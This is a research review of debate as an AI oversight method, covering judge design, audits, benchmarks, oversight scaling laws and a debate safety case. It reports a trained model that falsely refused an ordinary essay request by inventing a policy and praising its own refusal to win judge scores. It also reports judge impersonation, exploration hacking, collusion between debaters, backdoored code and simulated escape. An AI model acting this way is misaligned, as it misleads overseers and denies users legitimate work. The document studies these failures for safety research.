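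Models trained against judges that gave a score immediately soon earned nearly perfect scores from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges only delayed this. Other judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they reasoned before scoring. When models were trained against these judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

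The rise was not a real improvement. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused, claiming that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy forbidding exactly this request. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

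Further tests suggest why a trick learned against one judge worked on others. When the small judges were trained to reason without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models went back to tricks that gpt-oss-120b marked down. Copying the reasoning therefore seems to have given the small judges gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so whatever fooled them fooled it too. GPT-4.1 shared at least one weakness. In a related run, it treated demands in the model's answer as if they came from the user. These judges apparently had trouble separating the text they were judging from instructions about how to judge it. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick, but it still failed to detect it.

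Before training, two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, but they led to very different outcomes. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge that scored immediately using a marking guide reached 89.7, and a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring reached 89.3. A developer who uses human labels only to test a judge before training could miss such a difference. An opponent might have exposed the invented policy. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a similar trick, writing comments as if they came from the judge, disappeared late in training when there was a critic.

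### Sending people the uncertain cases

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "hybridisation" for combining separate labels from people and AI raters. In Jain and colleagues' version, the AI model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that agreed with the majority answer. People labelled the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. Combining the labels helped because the majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time on these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the model. When people could also see the model's evidence, they reached 84.5%.

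Raters with evidence completed about 15 ratings an hour, so collecting five or six ratings for each uncertain sentence takes about 100 hours. Collecting unassisted ratings for all 1,918 sentences, at 25 an hour, would take about 420 hours and be less accurate.

But the published accuracies imply that the model made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were in the uncertain sentences. The other 125, just over half, were in sentences that no person would see. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, and they acknowledge that it might not work as well on new ones.

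Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data and found no overall benefit from using confidence to choose between AI and human judgments. Across their eight sets of safety-related tasks, Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and a vote of three unassisted people was right on another 12.7% of items that Claude got wrong. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either source had it would therefore have given 78.0% accuracy. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and rater. Even with the best-performing selection rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than with the better of the two sources alone.

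The models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong. Sonnet gave a random right answer a higher confidence score than a random wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adjusting the scores to match average accuracy did not make them better at picking out errors. On tasks about deception, two selection methods missed many of the same errors that people had caught.

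Neither experiment involved debates. A debate judge can also be confidently wrong, like the gpt-oss judge that accepted a faulty program with 99% confidence, and debaters in training get more reward when the judge is more confident in them. If people labeled only the debates where the judge was unsure, they would miss the tricks that succeeded, so some human labels need to go to randomly chosen debates.

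### Auditing the judge

Without human verdicts, it can be hard to tell whether a lopsided result means an AI judge is biased. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes 60 debates between AI models on topics without an answer key. The researchers thought it impractical to collect several human verdicts per debate, so they used a jury of AI models. The jury was unanimous in only 38% of debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72%, although the topics were meant to be balanced. The researchers could not tell whether the jury was biased, so they did not base their main findings on its verdicts.

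A random audit would help, but it takes more verdicts than one might expect. If people are right with probability h and the judge with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

hp + (1 − h)(1 − p)

If an AI judge and the human auditors are each right about 85% of debates, and their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of them. If the judge's accuracy then drops to 70%, agreement drops to 64%. The 15-point fall in accuracy lowers agreement by only 10.5 points because the auditors also make mistakes. With 100 debates audited before the drop and 100 after it, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 13 points, which is larger than the real one. Auditing 400 debates each time reduces that margin to about 6 points but uses 800 of the 1,000 human verdicts. If the judge learned its errors from people like the auditors, they will tend to make the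 same mistakes, and these will count as agreement.

People who read the debates can learn things that the agreement rate doesn't show. If a trick appears in 5% of debates, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. A reader who recognises the trick can then use a program to search the whole run for more examples. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the invented policies by reading outputs, after every automatic score had missed them.

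A first audit could take place before training. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic has a large lead over the judge, and a few hundred reliable labels are enough to check this. Later audits should track changes in the judge's reliability. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast reliability declines may matter more than its level, although a less reliable judge does slow learning. With a rebuttal to read, their weakened judge started out less reliable than the standard one but declined at a similar rate, which would explain why the rebuttal worked so well. Developers can add the labels from each audit to the judge's training data, as long as the next audit uses new debates.

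## Why can the existing studies not be added up into one best design?

An audit shows how one judge is doing in one training run, after the developer has chosen a design. The published gains from adding an opponent, a panel or human labels can't be added up to make that choice, because they measure different things. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies about stories they could not read. In Elasky and colleagues' study, a critic raised one AI judge's macro-F1 by 14 points, but that judge could see the whole problem. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, debate beat RLAIF by 2 points, measured on the model's own answers.

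| Experiment | Task | Judge | Comparison | Measure | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Stories, read in a hurry | People | Quotations without arguments | Judge accuracy | None |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden stories | People | Forced consultancy | Judge accuracy | None |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden stories | People, AI | Forced consultancy | Judge accuracy | None |
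| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden articles, visible problems | AI | Forced and open consultancy, judge alone | Judge accuracy | None |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden stories | AI | One or two forced consultants | Judge accuracy | Debaters, judge |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Claims about COVID-19 | People, AI | Judge's earlier view, forced consultancy | Judge accuracy | None |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | Fact-checking | People, AI | People without help | Accuracy of ratings | None |
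| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | Safety-related ratings | People, AI | People without help, AI alone | Accuracy of ratings | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2026 | Law, surgery, an invented language | People | The AI's own answer | Judge accuracy | None |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known technologies | People, AI, groups | Judge's earlier view, forced consultancy | Judge accuracy | None |
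| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Expert-level questions | AI | Cooperative discussion | Judge accuracy | None |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programs, grid puzzles | AI | Open consultancy | Macro-F1 | None |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Programs, puzzles, formal proofs | AI | Judge without a critic | Answer accuracy | None (selection only) |
| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Competition mathematics | AI | RLAIF, training on correct answers | Answer accuracy | Debaters |
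| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Competition mathematics | AI | RLAIF, training on correct answers | Answer accuracy, Matthews correlation | Debaters |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Open-ended requests | AI | Other kinds of AI judge | Score from a stronger AI | Judges, writer |

"Forced" means that chance or the researchers decide which answer the consultant defends. Only two pairs of rows nearly match. Michael's and Khan's teams both asked people about stories hidden from them, but most of the debaters were people in Michael's experiment and AI models in Khan's. The other pair, two training experiments on competition mathematics, differs in models, judges and critique length.

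The researchers also chose their questions in ways that affect the results. Elasky and colleagues dropped several question collections because their answer keys were often wrong, and found that their models had already mastered others. Jiang's team kept questions on which two consultants disagreed. Arcadia Alignment first used questions that its proposer got right less than 60% of the time, then repeated the comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those it got right only some of the time. The general pattern held, but rebuttals helped more on the puzzles in the second set.

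### Whether the consultant may choose its answer

Suppose a judge believes a consultant 90% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge in an earlier experiment that behaved roughly like this. If the consultant is assigned an answer at random, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant picks its own answer and is right 88% of the time, the same judge is right 80% of the time. A debate whose judge is right 75% of the time is therefore 25 percentage points more accurate than consultancy with assigned answers, but 5 points less accurate than consultancy where the consultant chooses.

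In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should use the second comparison. In Roger's version, the expert picks a side and writes a justification, and its reward is the judge's confidence in that side. After training, the side it picks is the final answer. If the expert knows how convincing the best case for each answer is, it gets a higher reward by picking the correct answer whenever that answer has the more convincing case, even if it would prefer to deceive the judge.

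Open consultancy can even beat debate if judges are erratic. Suppose the strength of each case varies randomly from question to question, with a standard deviation of σ, and the correct side's case is stronger by 0.2σ on average. A debate judge who picks the stronger case is right only about 56% of the time. A consultant who can't predict the random part does best by arguing for the correct answer, so it chooses the right side every time.

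Roger calls the assumptions behind this model somewhat unrealistic, including the assumption that putting two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is. A commenter replied that debate depends on this comparison. An AI could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept either proof alone, but would have to choose between them after seeing both.

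Another commenter, who had worked on the consultancy experiments, defended forced consultancy. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% by always agreeing, which makes it hard to see what any supervision method adds. Starting every method at 50% makes the added information easier to measure. The commenter also thought that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the reward for winning also trains the choice of answer. Roger agreed that forced consultancy was a useful "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

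The choice of baseline can determine whether an experiment finds a gain. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people who first read an argument for each answer did better than other participants when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), but not significantly better overall. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions. If it had been wrong on half, as in forced consultancy, the same behaviour might have produced a clear overall gain.

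Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating both debate and forced consultancy on questions about hidden stories. None of the experiments in the table tested this. Recchia and colleagues point out that open consultancy was hard to beat reliably in their own work and in Kenton's 2024 study, even though both left out the training, which should have made it easier to beat. The nearest test is the RLAIF baseline in Kenton's 2026 experiment, where the model also chose its own answer. The model ended up impersonating the judge, which suggests that training can make false answers so convincing that c > i no longer holds.

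### Unequal budgets and unequal knowledge

Debate uses more computation than a single consultant, so some of its advantage might come from the extra computation. Khan and colleagues equalised the amount the judge had to read, but not the number of models arguing. Elasky and colleagues tried a second consultant with their two Qwen pairs, but left for later work the equivalent test on grid puzzles, where two of their three gains occurred.

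Kenton and colleagues report that debate also needed more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak. One model played both roles, so learning one role may have interfered with learning the other, but using two models would double the memory needed for weights. The experiment did not show whether RLAIF would have improved as much if the researchers had used the extra computing for a better judge.

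The debaters can cost far more than the judge. Arcadia Alignment made about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each question, which cost roughly $500, while judging the results cost about $3. A tenth of the debaters' budget would have paid for about 17 times as much judging. But a developer could spend that money only on a judge whose probabilities can be read directly from a single word, because the method requires one.

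Judges also differ in how much they know before the debate. Suppose debate lets a judge correctly answer 75% of the two-choice questions they would otherwise have to guess. A judge who knows none of the answers improves from 50% to 75%. One who already knows 60% of them improves from 80% to 90%, and one who knows 90% improves from 95% to 97.5%. Debate helps equally on the questions each judge would have guessed, but the reported gain is 25, 10 or 2.5 points.

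Hiding a text removes most of this prior knowledge. Other researchers measure it, either by testing unaided judges separately or by asking each judge for an answer before the debate. Carro and colleagues asked beforehand, and gave each person only one debate so that no earlier debate could influence the verdict. But people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the two ways of measuring prior knowledge could give different results for the same debates.

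### Two judges and two rankings

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong. Judge A accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while judge B accepts 80% and 10%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 665 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.65 |
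| Wrong answers as a share of those accepted | 15% | 5% |

Judge A is more accurate, but if accepted answers earn a reward, 15% of the answers it rewards are wrong, compared with 5% for judge B. Judge B also gives the model a stronger incentive to be right, because it is 70 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, compared with 55 points for judge A. But judge B withholds the reward from 140 correct answers, which could slow learning.

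For a one-off decision, the choice of judge depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Judge A makes 155 mistakes and judge B makes 170, so A is better if all mistakes are equally harmful. B becomes better once accepting a wrong answer does about 17% more harm than rejecting a right one.

The ranking by accuracy also depends on how often the answering model is wrong. Judge A is more accurate than judge B only if fewer than a third of the answers are wrong. With 500 wrong answers out of 1,000, judge A's accuracy would be 77.5% and judge B's would be 85%. Two experiments could therefore rank the same judges differently just because one used harder questions.

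Judging can get worse without harming the model's answers. In one of their 2026 tests, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead a weakened judge. Later in training, the critic invented arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as usual. An experiment that measured only the judge would have counted this as a failure, and one that measured only the answers would have missed the problem.

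### Attempts at a common yardstick

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues tested in 2022, was an early attempt to compare methods. The model sits between non-experts, who know less about the subject than it does, and experts, who can check the results. With the model's help, the non-experts try to match the experts. Researchers could use this test for debate, amplification or any other method, and compare how much of the gap between non-experts and experts each one closes.

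Sandwiching only works if the non-experts don't already know the answers, and Recchia and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did. On questions that people found hard, Recchia's own participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help, but the model alone was right significantly more often.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. A score based only on final answers would credit the person's supervision in all 72. Sandwiching also needs questions on which the model does better than the non-experts but worse than the experts, and these become rarer as models improve.

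According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four games between a supervisor and a stronger system: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. At the same gap in playing strength, debate had the highest success rate, though success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. The games differed in task as well as supervision method, so the ranking doesn't show which method would work best on a single task.

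Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that works for any method. Their agent score difference (ASD) compares the reward an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with the reward it earns by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29.

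Their argument against accuracy is that a judge who believes everything can score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who always agreed with it would be just as accurate without checking anything. That judge gives each answer a probability of 1 when the AI argues for it, so its ASD is zero. ASD also removes the need to choose between forced and open consultancy, because it tests both sides and doesn't assume how often the AI would choose each.

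Their experiment used a version based on squared errors to avoid infinite values. By their formula, this version equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so it runs from −2 to 2. If acceptance counts as a probability of 1 and rejection as 0, judge A from the example above scores 1.10 and judge B scores 1.40. The experiment used 100 of the school problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the AI agents had a calculator, but the judge did not.

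| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's lead over the unaided judge corresponds to only 7 to 9 percentage points in the difference between the two probabilities, and with 100 questions and one judge, that lead is uncertain. The unaided judge scores well because it could already solve many of the problems. A high ASD can therefore reflect easy questions as well as good supervision.

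The low score for consultancy is surprising because its judge heard from one side, as in the one-argument method, and could also ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning made the judge easier to manipulate. But they told only the consultants that their arguments did not have to be correct, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the questions.

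The ASD also depends on how well a model lies when told to. If it lies badly, the judge rejects the false answer and the method looks safer than it would with a skilled liar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that an average can hide rare but dangerous failures, and suggest reporting the worst cases as well. To predict how a method will do with stronger models, they check whether the ASD is higher with more persuasive agents. It was in debate, but there was no clear trend in consultancy. This check compares existing models, so it cannot show which tricks a model would learn if it were trained against the judge.

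### Why one component at a time is not enough

Even with a perfect measure, testing each component separately would not show how well the components work together. Judge A accepts 120 wrong answers. Suppose a critic would expose 90 of them, and a helper who searches for evidence would also expose 90. Either alone would leave 30. Together they would leave 30 if they find the same errors, about 8 if they find errors independently, and none if each finds everything the other misses. The separate tests would give the same results in all three cases.

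Whether one component helps can also depend on another. A critic is little help to a judge who is just as good at spotting errors, so improving the judge can remove the benefit of debate. The rebuttal in Kenton and colleagues' study helped a weakened judge but not the standard one. A panel adds little if its members make the same errors, and human labels help train a judge only if people recognise the tricks it has to resist.

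There are 16 ways to include or leave out debate, amplification, human annotation and a learned judge. Four of these have no person or model to give a verdict, which leaves 12. Testing each with and without training the debaters makes 24 conditions. Using three kinds of task makes 72, and using two sizes of gap between debater and judge makes 144. These conditions still include only one form of each component, so they don't compare a single critique with a longer debate, or one judge with a panel.

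Each condition also needs many verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, an experiment needs about 900 independent verdicts in each of the two conditions. Testing whether debate's gain is five points larger with a helper than without one takes roughly twice as many per condition, because it compares two differences. If people gave 1,800 verdicts in each of the four conditions, at ten minutes per verdict, they would spend 1,200 hours on this one question.

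Several studies have each tested some parts of a debate protocol. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people and more than 40 with AI judges, varying the type and number of judges and how they reached a joint verdict, but they did not train the debaters or give the judges helpers. Jain and colleagues combined human and AI ratings and tested several kinds of assistance, but their closest equivalent to a debate had no replies, and they did not train debaters. Arnesen and colleagues used human verdicts to train a judge and then trained debaters against it, but they did not compare this with amplification.

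Kenton and colleagues tested some alternatives to debate in the same training set-up. Showing the judge two solutions at once led the model to exploit the judge sooner than in ordinary RLAIF. Asking the model to set out its solution in numbered steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall rapidly. These comparisons are more informative than those between separate papers because the task and the models stayed the same, but they did not include human judges or helpers.

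Liu, Yu and colleagues call for judges that combine adversarial training, regularly updated instructions and votes from several models, but their experiments do not test that combination. None of the studies in the table compares all four components on the same questions with the same budget, so their results cannot show which combination is best.

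## Do results on checkable tasks carry over to answers nobody can check?

Even an experiment that compared every combination would need questions with known answers. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from mathematics, programs, logic puzzles and questions about texts, but supporters want to use debate for research plans, judgments of quality and work beyond human ability. Kenton and colleagues say they trained their debaters on competition mathematics largely because they could hold back the correct answers and use them to measure how well the protocol worked.

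### What changes without an answer key

In the mathematics runs without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the proposer's accuracy began to fall. On a task with no known answers, a developer would see only the rising approval, which looks like progress.

For tasks whose answers nobody can check, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. But that judge will miss any errors it shares with the judges used in training. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the invented policies that fooled the training judges also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training.

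Critics also lose their most effective kind of objection, a flaw the judge can test. In the programming debates, a critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could try it. Suppose instead that the question is whether to spend a year's budget on testing a reading programme in twelve schools. The critic objects that the schools volunteered, so their teachers may be unusually keen. This is true, but it would be true of most trials the team could afford. A critic might raise it honestly because it ruins the plan, or dishonestly because it sounds damaging. The judge has to decide how much it matters and can't settle that with a single test.

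Parts of the question are still checkable. A calculation can show whether twelve schools are enough to detect the expected effect, and a search can show whether someone has already run a similar trial. A debate could settle both points and leave the judge with less to weigh. The more the answer depends on how the judge weighs what remains, the less we can learn about it from the experiments on mathematics and code.

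Well-informed people sometimes disagree. Suppose 60% of qualified judges would fund the trial and 40% would not, even after reading everything. If each debate goes to one of them at random, recommending the trial earns a reward 60% of the time, while advising against it earns one 40% of the time. A model that maximizes its reward will recommend the trial every time, even though 40% of the judges would not fund it. If only 45% of the judges would fund it, the model would learn to advise against it every time.

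Researchers can still measure how often judges agree, but judges may agree because they share a bias. This was the doubt about the AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Some controversial questions can be checked, however. The claims about COVID-19 in Rahman and colleagues' experiment divided the public, but fact-checkers had already assessed them.

### Why Google DeepMind expects debate to matter here

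Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nearly every task is partly fuzzy, meaning that no program can fully check the result. Even a coding assistant should write maintainable code and should not pass its tests by subverting what the user wanted. Writing quality, taste and open-ended research are entirely fuzzy.

People cannot supply all the missing judgments, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. The Google DeepMind team therefore expects developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation, with debate making those rewards more accurate. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules, instead of judging answers themselves.

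Kenton's team worries most about what a model learns from a wrongly rewarded answer. A coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests that decide its reward. If training rewards enough tricks like this, the agent could come to assume in general that the ends justify the means. The team sees preventing such mistaken rewards as debate's main benefit for alignment, ahead of its use on training tasks designed to teach honesty.

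This is a good argument that fuzzy tasks need better judges, but it isn't evidence that debate will provide them. The team also expects strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, to find its flaws unless something prevents it. A critic prevented this in mathematics, where it could point to a skipped step, but a fair criticism of a research plan may need more than the critic's limit of 150 words.

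The method also depends on both debaters trying to win. Kenton and colleagues point out that two already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to cooperate in this way and training them against each other from then on.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Results might also fail to carry over because future systems will be much more capable than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as that gap grows. They treated it as a game in which one AI tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. After playing many models against each other, they gave each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

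p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until general ability reached some level, then rise linearly with it, and finally level off.

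In a simple counting game, two players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because any reply leaves 21 within reach, and the same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. Once a model has worked this out, being more intelligent doesn't help. The models' results roughly followed the predicted shape, with some exceptions among the weaker ones. These exceptions may arise because the general ratings depend partly on what people like in an answer.

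The researchers then tested four games that resemble oversight.

| Game | What the overseen AI tries to do | What the overseer does | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a secret killer, eliminate the villagers | Five villagers discuss who the killer is and vote | Helps both roles, the villagers more |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds | Picks an answer | Helps the judge but not the debaters |
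| Backdoor code | Hide a malfunction in a working program | Inspects the program | Helps both roles, the saboteur more |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to keep it contained | Helps the overseer; little effect on the AI |

The debate results from Engels and colleagues are encouraging because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. One would expect this if a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. The main results came from questions about common misconceptions. Hidden stories and logic puzzles gave a similar pattern, but on a set of yes-or-no questions, greater ability made little difference in either role. The study tests a wider gap in ability, but all of its questions had answer keys, so it doesn't test fuzzier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that debaters might collude, or might argue better for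 some views regardless of whether those views are true.

Average win rates in the code game can be misleading. Stronger models won more often as saboteurs, mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the hidden malfunctions that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

Wargames comes closest to a task without an answer key. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated five simulated months from the two players' plans and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable AIs hardly did better, even after the researchers changed the rules to bring out a difference. The researchers suggest that the models may have used similar strategies. Another possible explanation is that the narrator couldn't distinguish better plans from worse ones. There is no independent record of whether a plan would have worked, so the results can't show whether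 either explanation is right.

A further limitation of the study is that, in all four games, the researchers prompted the models to deceive because they had no practical way to train so many of them to do it. Training might produce tactics that prompting does not.

### Chains of overseers

One response to a large gap is to cross it in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each stage is easier than a single large jump, but all the stages have to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply.

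The arithmetic is simplest when each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let D be the whole gap in general ability, n the number of stages, and A the overseer's lead in game rating over an opponent of equal general ability. At each stage the overseer leads by A − D/n points, so the chain succeeds with probability

(1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)))ⁿ

For a gap of 500 points, this formula gives the following results.

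| Overseer's lead at equal ability (A) | One stage | Two stages | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| 400 | 36.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 44.1% |

A chain of oversight stages helps only when the game already favours overseers. Without that advantage, each extra stage mostly adds another chance to fail. As the advantage grows, the best number of stages approaches D × ln 10 / 400, where D is the gap. For this gap, that is about three.

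Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success across a gap of 400 points, using the ratings from their own games and the best number of stages for each game. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames, and it was lower for stronger systems.

Debate's large apparent lead largely reflects a higher baseline, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. A score of 51.7% is only about 3% of the way from guessing to perfect judging. The estimate is therefore a poor reason to prefer debate, and it suggests that a judge so much weaker than the debaters would learn very little from them.

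Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the stages are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors could compound or shrink along a real chain. If a model hides a flaw from the first overseer and then becomes the second overseer, it might let the same flaw through in the next model. On fuzzy tasks, nobody would have an answer key to confirm that a model was fit to oversee the next one.

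### The safety case, claim by claim

Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, which UK AISI also published as a post in 2025, lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for work that people can't check. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers AI research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the system discusses ideas with the developers but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

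The argument has four main claims: the debaters learned to play well in training, good play leads to correct answers, the system stays accurate while in use, and its remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. The table breaks these down. M is an imaginary debate, far too large to run, in which people's judgments settle every possible line of argument.

| Claim | About the judge? | Proposed evidence | What is still missing |
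|---|---|---|---|
| **The debaters play well** | | | |
| Good players exist within realistic computing limits | No | A proof | A link from the proof to models that training can produce |
| Training has settled down | No | Little further improvement; sensible-looking outputs | A way to rule out settling on poor play |
| It has settled on nearly the best play | No | Results for simpler games; tests for unexplored strategies | Reliable tests of that kind |
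| **Good play gives correct answers** | | | |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as M | No | A proof | A protocol that works for unstable arguments |
| M's structure leads to the truth | Partly | Theoretical arguments | An answer to truths known only from experience, and to words used in shifting senses |
| People's systematic errors are limited | Yes | Trial debates; comparison with known answers | Evidence for fuzzy questions; a standard for "limited" |
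| The AI judge imitates people accurately | Yes | Tests that it is incapable of deliberate deception | An argument that works for more capable judges |
| Small errors don't change M's result | Partly | None yet | Any evidence for realistic questions |
| **Accuracy lasts** | Indirectly | Continued debate training during use | A method for uses where one mistake is serious |
| **Remaining mistakes are tolerable** | Indirectly | Analysis of threats; limits on the number of harmful actions | Protection against slow, subtle sabotage and coordination between runs |

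When UK AISI published the post, there was no proof yet that debate approximates M. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published one for prover-estimator debate, assuming stability. The claims about human judgment have not advanced in the same way, because a theorem can't establish how people judge.

UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. On questions with known answers, researchers can compare people's verdicts with the truth, but the results may not carry over to other questions. On questions without known answers, they can check whether verdicts look reasonable or show familiar biases, but these checks can miss unfamiliar biases. Accuracy on checkable questions also varies widely, from 88% in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories to about 51% in Liu and colleagues' detective cases. It is hard to know which of these a debate about a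 research plan would resemble.

The AI judge adds a separate risk because it could deliberately misrepresent people's views, perhaps in cooperation with the debaters. A developer might be able to show that the judge is incapable of this, since it doesn't have to be superhuman to imitate people. UK AISI leaves open whether that argument would hold for a capable judge.

Several claims marked "no" still depend on the judge in practice. Exploration hacking can prevent good play: a debater deliberately avoids a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from discovering it. To test for this, a developer could freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But more exploration is useful only if the judge rewards the right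 things, because under a poor judge, debaters who explore more may find more ways to fool it.

The final claim also depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and would need five harmful actions to sabotage a paper. If mistakes occur independently and every mistake is harmful, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. If the real error rate is 0.5%, the chance is 56%. A developer would have to tell these two rates apart on questions without an answer key, using a judge whose own error rate may be higher than either.

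As an extra check on the finished paper, the developer trains a checker through debate and uses the paper only if it passes all of several further debates. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of missing a false claim, that claim would pass ten debates about once in a thousand tries. But if the judge had a misconception that made the claim look true, the claim could pass all ten every time. The rule would also reject some sound papers, since one that independently had a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

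Buhl and colleagues chose a setting where a few mistakes are tolerable because developers can correct the system through further training. They also excluded questions that involve value judgments, in part because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about AI research than about moral or emotional matters. Even a complete version of their case would therefore not cover value judgments, which are among the questions reasonable judges disagree about most. For settings where a single mistake could be serious, UK AISI suggests debating possible actions before the system takes any of them, but has not worked out an argument that this would be enough.

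UK AISI concludes that the argument is not very strong with current techniques. It hopes that partial evidence from debate could still add to other evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

### How far institutions can be relied on

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could fill these gaps in time. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). They took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener showed how much he disagreed by how high he raised his hand. Yudkowsky began by saying he expects "superalignment", the task of aligning systems far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled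 strong disagreement.

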